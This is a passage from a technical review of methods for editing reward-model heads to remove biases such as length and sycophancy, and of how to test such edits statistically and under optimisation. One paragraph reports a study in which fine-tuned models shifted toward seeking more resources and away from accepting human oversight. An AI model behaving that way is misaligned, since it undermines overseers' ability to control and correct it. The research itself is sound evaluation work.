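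The paper is also inconsistent about whether RM-Bench was used to choose the edit strength. Its setup section and two appendices mention only the development split, while two later sections describe balancing target accuracy against RM-Bench performance. If the later sections are right, RM-Bench is not an independent check, and the reported averages are biased upwards. This bias probably matters little for RM-Mistral's gain of 20.7 points but could account for part of a gain of 1 or 2. The losses on code and mathematics would also be stronger evidence of side effects, because they remained even though the edit strength was chosen partly to preserve RM-Bench performance.

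### Fixing the categories and the acceptable losses

The rest of this section recommends a set of checks. None of the reward-model papers discussed so far carries out all of them. The checks are based on gaps in those papers and on methods that other researchers use to test compressed or retrained language models.

The first step, before estimating any direction, is to list the categories the edit must leave unchanged and how much accuracy each may lose. The list should include cases where the unwanted property is legitimate, such as real citations if the target is invented ones, questions with settled answers if the target is missing hedges, and users who are right if the target is flattery. These cases differ greatly along the removed directions, so the edit is most likely to harm them. The list should also include ordinary material with no obvious connection to the target, such as code.

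The acceptable loss in each category should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer might accept a loss of 3 points on casual chat but only 1 on refusing dangerous requests. Fein and colleagues' non-inferiority test used a single 5-point margin for the whole benchmark, so an edit could pass even if the score in one category fell sharply.

Limiting losses is enough if the developer doesn't mind unplanned improvements, but a claim that behaviour is unchanged must also rule out large gains. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which tests methods for running language models more efficiently, uses a suitable rule. It sets the smallest difference that matters at 0.3 points on its rating scale and treats two versions as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −0.3 and +0.3.

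An experiment on fine-tuned models supports scoring each category separately rather than using one overall score. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on subtly harmful advice and looked for changes in behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although two kinds had clearly shifted: how readily a model sought more resources for itself and whether it accepted human oversight.

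### Scoring every strength from stored hidden states

Editing the head does not change the hidden states, so a developer needs to run the large network only once per response. With 4,096 numbers per state in 32-bit precision, storing the states for both responses in all 967 test pairs takes about 32 megabytes. The stored states must be the ones the head receives, after any normalisation, and scoring them with the original w should reproduce the model's original scores.

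For a fixed subspace, testing every strength takes even less. Let u₁, …, u_k be the orthonormal basis, and let Δh again be the hidden state of the better response minus that of the worse one. The edit changes the pair's margin by

−α Σ_j (w·u_j)(u_j·Δh)

This is the formula for a single direction, summed over the basis. If q is the sum and m is the old margin, the new margin is m − αq, so m and q determine the result for each pair at every strength α. If m and q have the same sign, the ranking changes when α passes m/q. Otherwise it never changes, because α is not negative. Sorting these values of m/q gives the exact strength at which each correct ranking breaks, so the developer doesn't have to guess how finely to space the strengths to try.

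Before editing the head, one can predict the average change in a category's margins by averaging q over that category. The individual terms can also suggest which part of the subspace causes a loss, although, unlike their sum, they depend on the choice of basis. A term along an SVD basis vector usually mixes several concepts, so it does not measure the effect of any single concept.

The average is a warning sign, not a substitute for examining individual pairs. Take the readout w = (3, 1, 2) again and remove the first two axes, which leaves (0, 0, 2). Suppose a small non-target category contains two pairs:

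| Δh | Old margin | q | New margin at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.3, −0.2) | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| (−0.4, −0.3, 0.2) | −1.1 | −1.5 | 0.4 |

The average q is zero, so the formula correctly predicts no average change in the margin. Accuracy stays at 50%, but both rankings reverse at α = 0.73. The spread of q within a category and the number of correct pairs with margins smaller than αq therefore matter as much as the mean of q.

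### Counting changes in both directions

Researchers who compress language models have found the same cancellation on a large scale. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models with versions that store their weights at lower precision. Accuracy on seven standard tests changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When they pruned models by deleting some of the weights, flips also increased steadily while accuracy barely changed.

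Gains and losses can balance even when most answers are right to begin with. According to Dutta and colleagues, this happens because models tend to have lower confidence in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily. On a broad knowledge test, the crudest compression they tested changed 5.0% of one 70-billion-parameter model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

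New errors and corrections cancel out in the accuracy score even more easily when a reward model chooses between two responses. In a test with four options, a wrong answer that changes may become a different wrong answer, but reversing a wrong ranking of two responses always corrects it. Suppose a head ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and an edit reverses 5% of the correct rankings and 20% of the wrong ones. The edit breaks 4% of all pairs and repairs another 4%, so accuracy stays at 80% even though 8% of pairs have a different winner.

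Repaired rankings do not make up for broken ones if the broken ones share a feature. The developer should therefore report the numbers of repaired and broken rankings separately for each category and read a sample of the broken pairs. For instance, if most of the newly wrong code pairs involve a correct program with long comments, the edit has probably removed useful weight on explanation.

Some flips can occur without any edit, because running a network with a different batch size changes the rounding. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small model that chooses between options can be compressed, measures this noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and orderings. The floor is zero with stored hidden states, since both heads score exactly the same vectors, but it matters again when the developer tests the finished model.

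### How much a test of a given size can show

Both heads score the same pairs, so the analysis should use the change in each pair instead of comparing two separate accuracies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for such paired differences. For right-or-wrong outcomes it simplifies. Let b be the share of pairs that become wrong and c the share that become right. The change in accuracy is c − b, and its standard error over n pairs is approximately

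√[(b + c − (c − b)²) / n]

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If 10% of 690 pairs change ranking and the gains and losses balance, the interval for the change in accuracy is ±2.4 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of pairs would give about ±4.2 points at 80% accuracy, so comparing results pair by pair narrows the interval by nearly half without extra data.

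The next table gives the half-width of the interval, in points, for several category sizes. The first four sizes come from groups in *HARVE*'s test set.

| Pairs | Example | 5% change ranking | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | Crafted distractors | 6.5 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| 70 | Burden inversion | 5.2 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 193 | All style over substance | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 690 | All non-target pairs | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
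| 2,000 | A larger test set | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

A finding of no significant change in a category of 46 pairs is therefore very weak evidence that the edit is harmless there. Suppose the edit makes five correctly ranked pairs wrong and corrects none, which lowers accuracy by 10.9 points. With so few changes the formula is unreliable, and an exact test is better. The exact McNemar test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the changed pairs at least this unevenly. For five out of five, the two-sided probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so the drop would be reported as not significant.

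Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. If 10% of pairs change ranking, detecting a 5-point change in a category 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 310 pairs. A 3-point change takes about 870 pairs and a 2-point change about 1,960. Few benchmarks have categories of that size. A developer who can't collect more pairs can at least report the largest loss consistent with the data. With 46 pairs, 10% of them changing and no net loss, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss would be nearly 8 points.

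Liu and colleagues do not report how many pairs changed in each direction, so intervals for their results depend on an assumption about how many pairs changed ranking. RM-Mistral lost 5.9 points on legal non-target pairs. The interval is ±3.7 if 10% of those pairs changed ranking and ±5.3 if 20% did, so the loss is probably real in either case. The 4.7-point losses on style over substance are borderline if 10% changed, with an interval of ±4.4. The overall losses of 1.6 and 1.9 points would be within the range expected from chance.

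These intervals can be too narrow because related comparisons are not independent. RM-Bench's three hard comparisons for a prompt share the same question and much of the same content, so the 684 comparisons on code come from only 228 prompts. If the changes within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 684 comparisons carry as much information as 342 independent ones. Miller recommends computing the standard error over groups of related questions, which made it up to three times as large on the real tests he examined. With a correlation of 0.5 and 20% of comparisons changing, Skywork-V2-Qwen3's 7.0-point loss on code has an interval of ±4.7 points and GRM-Llama-3.2's 7.4-point loss on mathematics has one of ±3.1, so both intervals still exclude zero.

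Testing many categories also produces false alarms. With 13 independent categories and no real changes, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 49%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across all comparisons, including those a researcher might leave out of the write-up. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to more than two models on the same questions, which also works for comparing one head edited at several strengths.

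The correction is appropriate for a claim that the edit harmed a particular category, but unnecessary for a claim that the loss in every category is below its limit, provided every category must pass its own test. Requiring every test to pass is already strict. If the edit were safe and each of 13 independent tests had a 90% chance of passing, all 13 would pass only about 25% of the time. This is a reason to choose a few large categories over many small ones.

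### Keeping one test set unopened

Choosing an edit's settings based on test results makes those results look better than they should. Suppose an edit has no real effect on non-target accuracy at any of five strengths, and each measured change has a standard error of 1.2 points, as it would if 10% of 690 pairs changed. If the five errors were independent, the best of the five would show a gain of 1.4 points on average. Neighbouring strengths change many of the same pairs, so the real bias is smaller, but it grows if the developer also tries different directions and sets of targets.

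The solution is to split each category into two parts, using one to choose the edit and scoring the other with an edited head only after the edit is final. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) applies the same principle to test whether shortening source documents changes which of two question-answering models does better. In each of 5,000 random splits, it uses half of the questions to select pairs of models that are at least 5 points apart, and the other half to see whether their order reverses. It then subtracts the rate of reversals with the full documents, because some reversals would happen by chance.

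Kaplan chose two kinds of behaviour to study because they had shifted in a preliminary run. Reusing the same questions would have exaggerated the shift, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both and reported only the results from those. Likewise, a developer whose edit fails on the held-out set can use that set to diagnose the failure, but needs a new set to test the revised edit.

For *HARVE*, this would mean choosing α on the development pairs and part of RM-Bench, then reporting results on the rest of RM-Bench by domain. All three comparisons for a prompt should go into the same part, because otherwise the developer would choose α on some versions of an answer and test it on others.

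### Random edits of the same size

A loss of 2 points on code could mean that the removed directions carried information about code, or that any change of that size to the head would have had the same effect. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a control edit.

Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions is too weak a control. By the k/d baseline, removing four random directions in 4,096 dimensions takes away about 0.1% of the head's squared length. This changes almost no rankings, so nearly any real edit would look both harmful and effective by comparison.

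A fairer control removes a random direction that has as much of w along it as the real subspace does. Only one direction is needed, because the real edit subtracts a multiple of the single vector Pw. Let c be the length of Pw divided by the length of w. Draw a random unit vector z at right angles to w, and write ŵ for w scaled to length 1. The control direction is

r = cŵ + √(1 − c²) z

The control direction has cosine c with w, and removing it at the same α changes the head by the same distance as the real edit. The control head is (1 − αc²)w minus a vector of length αc√(1 − c²)‖w‖ along the random direction z. With c = 0.5 and α = 1.25, for example, the disturbance is large: the control head keeps 69% of the original head and adds a random component 54% as long as the original. With stored hidden states, scoring a hundred such heads takes seconds, and the developer can see where the real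 edit falls in the range of their scores.

If the real edit raises target accuracy far more than the controls do, the directions represent something about the targets. If it also lowers accuracy on code more than nearly all the controls do, the directions probably overlap with something the head needs for code, and the developer should look for better-matched pairs or protect that information. If the loss on code is typical of the controls, the edit may be too large, and the developer should first try a lower α.

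A purely random z may disturb the scores less than a concept direction would. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly picks up the many directions in which they vary little. To get a control direction along which real responses differ, one can instead add up the differences between ordinary pairs of responses with random signs, then remove the part along w.

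*HARVE* selects only misranked pairs, and another control tests the effect of this selection. The developer randomly swaps the "sound" and "flawed" labels within the training pairs and repeats the procedure, including the filter. The selection gives the resulting directions positive cosines with w, but they have no consistent relation to the flaw. If the original directions improve the targets more than these do, that is evidence that the correct labels mattered.

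The test itself also needs controls to show that it can detect damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulates its main statistics twice before running any model, once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* includes two deliberately damaged versions of a model, with predicted losses of 0.59 and 1.05 rating points. The test detected both and put them in the right order, though the measured losses were about twice the predicted ones.

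To check how well the test detects damage to a reward head, one can deliberately remove a direction known to be useful. A good candidate is the average difference between better and worse code answers, estimated on separate pairs. Removing more of this direction should lower accuracy on code further, and the smallest loss that the test reliably detects shows how much weight to give a result of no change.

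### Changes that rankings miss

Ranking accuracy doesn't reflect changes in the size of the scores, such as the smaller margins that Fein and colleagues found on *RewardBench 2*. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction reduced the average score gap between correct and incorrect responses from 20.2 to 5.2, while removing the length direction left it at 19.8. Yet no Skywork model lost more than 0.1 points of accuracy from the uncertainty edit. In AllenAI's model, the same edit raised the average score by 1.0 for correct responses and 0.9 for incorrect ones. The gap hardly changed, but a developer who keeps only responses scoring above zero would keep more incorrect ones.

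If an edit shrinks every margin to a quarter of its size, multiplying all the scores by 4 restores the margins, and a constant shift can be subtracted. A change that differs between categories is harder to correct. Suppose a typical margin is 4 for both code and legal questions, and an edit reduces it to 1 for code only. All the rankings can stay the same, but a model trained on the scores now gains only a quarter as much from improving its code as from improving its legal answers. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't fix this imbalance.

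To catch this, the developer can compute the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt, before and after the edit, and compare the ratio of after to before across categories. If the ratios are similar, the edit mostly changed the scale of the scores. If one category has a much lower ratio, the edit shrank the score differences between responses in that category more than in the others, even if the responses are still ranked correctly.

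The change in Bradley–Terry probability measures an edit's effect on an individual pair, even when the ranking stays the same. When a margin falls from 4 to 1, the probability that the better response wins falls from 98% to 73%. *Sirius-Tiamat* averages such changes over all its test items to detect differences too small to reverse any decision. For a reward head, it makes sense to rescale the edited scores to match the original overall spread, then average the change in probability within each category. These averages reflect only the change that rescaling can't fix, and they indicate which categories most need a test under optimisation.

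## July to November 2026: new data and optimisation against the edited score

An edited reward head can pass every check on a fixed set of response pairs and still fail in use. A direction estimated on one kind of text may miss the concept in another. A model trained on the edited scores may also write responses unlike any in the test set. The *HARVE* experiments did not include such training. Work from the second half of 2026 examines both problems.

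### A bank of edits for new datasets

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September, prepares one edit for each of seven attributes and later chooses among them for each new dataset. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji use, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Three of the five authors also worked on *HARVE*, but BiasReducer estimates its directions from 53,678 general preference pairs, whereas a *HARVE* edit used at most 48. The procedure has five steps:

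1. Train an encoder that turns the difference in hidden state between two responses into a shorter list of numbers, together with a decoder that reconstructs the difference from that list. Training ties one number, the coordinate z_a, to each attribute a. The length coordinate, for example, has to follow differences in word count, rise when a rewrite lengthens a response and fall when a rewrite shortens it.
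2. Compute the direction C_a = Cov(h, z_a) over individual responses.
3. Subtract α times the projection of w onto C_a. Try twelve values of α from 0.125 to 2, and keep the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 separate preference pairs by more than 2 points.
4. For a new dataset, rank the attributes by how strongly the original score covaries with z_a, rank them again by how much each edit changes the scores, and add the two ranks. This step needs responses and scores but no preference labels.
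5. Apply the top-ranked edit, or combine up to four.

At α = 1, step 3 makes the score uncorrelated with z_a on the training data. LEACE uses the same condition, but BiasReducer meets it by plain orthogonal projection. The coordinate is only a proxy for the attribute. On held-out data, the correlation between a coordinate and the measured attribute averaged 0.55, so a score that is uncorrelated with the length coordinate can still rise with word count.

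The average change in the scores is α times a fixed number, so the rule for choosing α always picks the largest value within the accuracy limit, whether or not that value gives neutrality. If removing an attribute reduces accuracy only slightly, α can rise to 2, which fully reverses the original reward.

The second ranking in step 4 also has a weakness, because it counts the whole change in each score, including any part that is the same for every response. If the average hidden state has a large component along C_a, an edit can rank high mainly because it shifts all the scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the order of the responses.

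### Combining edits in sequence

When BiasReducer combines edits, it does not first build an orthonormal basis. It applies each edit to the head that the previous edit produced, so the result depends on the order. For two directions with projection matrices P₁ and P₂ and strengths α₁ and α₂, the heads from the two orders differ by

α₁α₂(P₂P₁ − P₁P₂)w

This difference is zero for every w only if the directions are parallel or at right angles. With w = (3, 1, 2) and two directions whose cosine is 0.6, the difference has length 1.52 at full strength, while w itself has length 3.74. Weaker edits reduce the difference. On RM-Bench, BiasReducer edited Skywork's Qwen3-1.7B reward model at strength 0.875 for sycophancy and 0.5 for formatting, which would multiply the difference by 0.44. On another benchmark, BiasReducer edited the same model at strength 1.5 for length and 1.0 for formatting, which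 would multiply it by 1.5.

The order of the edits also affects their strengths. The 2-point limit applies to the combined head, so early edits use up the allowance, and the method then weakens or skips later ones. Two datasets that lead to the same four edits in a different order can therefore produce different heads.

Liu and colleagues do not discuss the order of edits, but one of their results shows that adding an edit can reduce the gain. On a benchmark of human preferences, InternLM2-7B gained 16.3 points from one edit, 7.1 from two, 13.8 from three and 18.9 from four. Overlapping directions could explain the dip, or the second edit may have been a bad choice for that model.

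### What the benchmark gains measure

The table gives mean accuracy over five reward models. The fine-tuned version received further training on the source pairs and on extra pairs built from them to reduce bias.

| Benchmark | Unedited | Fine-tuned | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
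| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The combined edits gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, and accuracy rose for every model on every benchmark. Side effects on the hard comparisons look smaller than *HARVE*'s. Across four subject areas and five models, accuracy fell in two of the 20 cases, by less than a point each time.

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the hardest to interpret. The benchmark consists of 1,000 pairs in which the rejected response was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting, so a scorer that always chose the shorter response would get 100%. For the Qwen3-1.7B reward model, the length edit gained 4.0 points at α = 1 and 16.4 at its selected strength, so most of the improvement came from penalising length. The benchmark leaves out pairs where people preferred the longer response, as do the hard comparisons in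 RM-Bench. The only protection for those cases is the limit on lost accuracy in the general preference data, which is measured precisely but averaged over all 13,172 pairs.

The choice of direction mattered more than any other part of the method that the researchers varied. One alternative to C_a is the decoder's vector for the attribute, the direction it uses to rebuild a hidden-state difference from z_a. Single edits along the decoder vectors gained 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 along the covariance directions. This is probably because the decoder vector describes what changes when one coordinate moves and the others stay fixed, while the covariance includes everything that tends to accompany the attribute in real responses. The covariance direction can therefore overlap more with w, but it can also include useful features.

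Another experiment suggests that these directions are broad. When the researchers stopped tying the coordinates to measured attributes such as word count, the average correlation with the intended attribute fell to 0.17. The combined edits still raised scores by 7.1 points on RM-Bench and 13.7 on Arena-StyleConflict, but by only 2.8 on JudgeBiasBench. An edit labelled "length" or "confidence" may therefore work on the first two benchmarks largely by removing a general preference for elaborate answers.

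Choosing edits separately for each dataset helped on two of the three benchmarks. One edit chosen per dataset gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, compared with 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 for a fixed edit of the single attribute that looked best on the source data. A fixed sycophancy edit lowered RM-Mistral's accuracy on all three. The selection seems fairly reliable. The chosen edits included the most helpful one in 30 of 35 combinations of reward model and JudgeBiasBench subset, whereas four edits picked at random would be expected to include it in 20. However, the method uses the test responses, without their labels, to choose the edits. A developer who trains a model on the scores can't do this, because the model hasn't yet produced the responses that will be scored.

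### Concept directions depend on who wrote the examples

A direction can also fail on new data because of how researchers produced the examples used to compute it. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the same prompts to write pairs of responses that differ in one named concept. They then computed a difference of means for each concept from the hidden states of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each language model's pairs.

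To separate real disagreement from noise, they split each writer's pairs in half and compared the directions from the two halves. The last column gives the share of the head's response to the second writer's direction that would remain after removing the first writer's direction. This share is 1 − c, where c is the cosine between the two directions, if the head responds equally to both.

| Concept | Cosine between writers | Cosine between halves, each writer | Response left after the edit |
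|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850, 0.945 | 125% |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972, 0.952 | 24% |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971, 0.942 | 23% |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956, 0.986 | 17% |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990, 0.981 | 7% |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961, 0.981 | 5% |

The mean cosine between writers was 0.667, while the halves agreed at about 0.95, so small samples do not explain the disagreement between writers. The two directions for repetition were partly opposed, even though both sets of examples looked correct on inspection. The evidence covers only six concepts, two writers and one reward model, but it gives reason to distrust any edit whose training and test pairs come from the same writer, as *HARVE*'s legal pairs do. BiasReducer depends less on rewrites because it also uses natural differences between responses and computes C_a on natural text.

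Eldagla and colleagues recommend either naming the writer or averaging the direction over several writers. Averaging makes sense for confidence or formatting, where the two versions mostly agree. The average of the two repetition directions would have a cosine of only 0.61 with each, so it would be a poor estimate of both. This suggests that the two models wrote about different things under the name "repetition".

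The paper's main experiment also gives evidence on how much damage a small edit can do. It used the same reward model's hidden states to fit a new linear readout to people's choices in Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries. The new readout had a cosine of only 0.055 with the original head, yet their scores had a correlation of 0.75. Projecting the original head's direction out of the new readout removed 0.3% of the readout's squared length and lowered accuracy on Community Alignment from 70.5% to 66.3%. On a second dataset, PRISM, accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. The paper states that this removal does not change accuracy, which fits the PRISM result but not the Community Alignment one. These figures come from only one split of each dataset.

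### How removing one bias can increase another

Even when a direction transfers well to new text, removing it may cause problems once a model trains on the edited scores. Lamparth and colleagues presented this problem at ICML 2026 as "reward bias substitution", in which a correction reduces one bias and optimisation then increases another that is correlated with it.

Let β be the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is the model that training starts from. Ideally, training produces a model whose probability of giving a response to a prompt is proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(score/β). High-scoring responses become more common, and so do any features that tend to accompany them.

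Lamparth and colleagues work through an example in which three features of a response, length, confidence and correctness, follow a joint normal distribution. Each has mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference model's responses. Length has a correlation of −0.4 with confidence and 0.3 with correctness, and confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. The score is 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence + 1 × correctness, although only correctness matters. With β = 1, training shifts the features' averages by the covariance matrix times the vector of score weights.

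| Score used in training | Mean length | Mean confidence | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Weight on length removed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Removing the reward for length has the intended effect on length, but confidence rises and correctness falls, although the score gives both the same weight as before. Confidence rises because long responses tend to be less confident, so the reward for length had been holding it down. Lamparth and colleagues describe this side effect as pressure moving to another feature, which can suggest that the edit adds a reward for confidence, but in this example it doesn't.

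### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the outcome

In general, removing a weight a on length changes mean confidence by −aρ/β and mean correctness by −aσ/β, where ρ and σ are the correlations of length with confidence and with correctness. These are correlations within the reference model's responses, so a benchmark of responses from other models does not measure them. In the table, the score, the edit and the benchmark stay the same, with a = β = 1, and only the model to be trained varies.

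| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Improvement, but with another bias increased |
| −0.4 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The proof by Lamparth and colleagues takes the same approach. It constructs four reference models that lead to these four outcomes while everything measured on the benchmark stays identical, including ranking accuracy, correlation with length and any other statistic computed from it. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response.

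The assumptions are fairly mild for a result of this type. The result assumes that prompts have a single turn, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that scores and features are bounded on the reference model's responses. It also assumes that no tracked feature is a weighted sum of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Real training only approximates the optimum, and some features break the last condition (a very short response can't contain many bullet points). Neither departure seems likely to solve the problem with fixed benchmarks.

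The more important limit is that the theorem shows a benchmark can't rule out substitution, but doesn't estimate how often it occurs. The theorem also assumes that the benchmark responses come from a different source than the model to be trained. A developer who samples responses from that model can use the formula for the ideal result to make a rough forecast, by weighting each response by e^(score/β) and computing the average length or confidence for each prompt under the old and new heads. This takes little extra work if the hidden states are stored. The forecast becomes unreliable when β is small, because a few responses then carry nearly all the weight.

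A second theorem states that measuring true quality and every unwanted feature after optimisation is enough to distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines them. In practice, developers can measure only a proxy for quality and the features they think of. Lamparth and colleagues therefore say that such a test can rule out substitution only among the measured features. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy with two or more reference models. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough to establish success by this standard.

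### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To show substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of a Skywork reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. The penalty corrects the score and leaves the head unedited.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
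| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and any change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

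A well-fitted edit might not produce the same changes. The researchers set the penalty by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model overvalued length. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model gave wordy mathematical solutions lower scores, so there may have been little reward for length to remove. Too strong a penalty could make answers worse simply by making them too short. The rise in confidence is also small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy, and the experiment does not test whether one contributed to the other. It shows that a correction can shorten responses as planned and leave accuracy unchanged on one test, yet greatly reduce it on another.

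The researchers also tested published corrections by using reward models to pick the best of many responses. The length correction by Huang and colleagues had nearly eliminated the overall correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval. But among responses to the same prompt, the correlation became negative in all four of the newer reward models, and in three of them it was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics questions, the correlation was positive in all five models after the correction, and one model's accuracy at picking solutions fell by 3.6 points.

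### Training on the edited head's scores

BiasReducer's downstream tests are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models on scores from RM-Mistral, using either its original head or one with several edits. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their responses to 100 new prompts, rating quality from 1 to 10 and marking whether each response was unnecessarily verbose and whether it was sycophantic.

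| Model and training scores | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original head | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited head | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original head | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited head | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

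The edited head prevented most of the growth in length for Qwen3-4B and reversed it for Llama. Sycophancy also fell. Lamparth and colleagues had found that, among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. Discouraging length could therefore have increased sycophancy. The edited head may have avoided this because BiasReducer can include a sycophancy edit in the combination.

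The evidence for higher quality is weak. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and the two trained models' ratings on the same prompt correlate at 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference in means is about ±0.4. Qwen3-4B's gain of 0.24 would be well within that range, and Llama gained nothing. The sycophancy figures are based on only a few responses, 8 against 4 for Qwen3-4B and 11 against 3 for Llama. There was one reward model, one judge and apparently one training run per head, so variation between runs could also account for some of the differences.

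Selecting the best of 16, 64 or 256 responses, without any training, gave similar results. With 256 candidates, the edited head's choices averaged 228 words for Qwen3-4B and 225 for Llama, compared with 265 and 267 for the original head, while quality was almost the same (4.97 against 4.96, and 4.49 against 4.43). Between 64 and 256 candidates, the share of verbose responses rose by 4 and 5 points among the edited head's choices, and by 1 and 2 points among the original head's. The larger rise may be noise, but it is also consistent with stronger selection favouring verbosity that the edit had missed.

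The tests also leave out the two things that went wrong under the length penalty. The judge was asked whether each response was more confident than its evidence allowed, but the paper reports no results for that question and no test of factual accuracy. The quality rating was supposed to account for correctness, but the judge saw only the prompt and the response, with no reference answer, so it could have missed confident factual errors. Running the trained models on TriviaQA and asking them to state their confidence would show whether an edited head avoids the damage that the length penalty caused.
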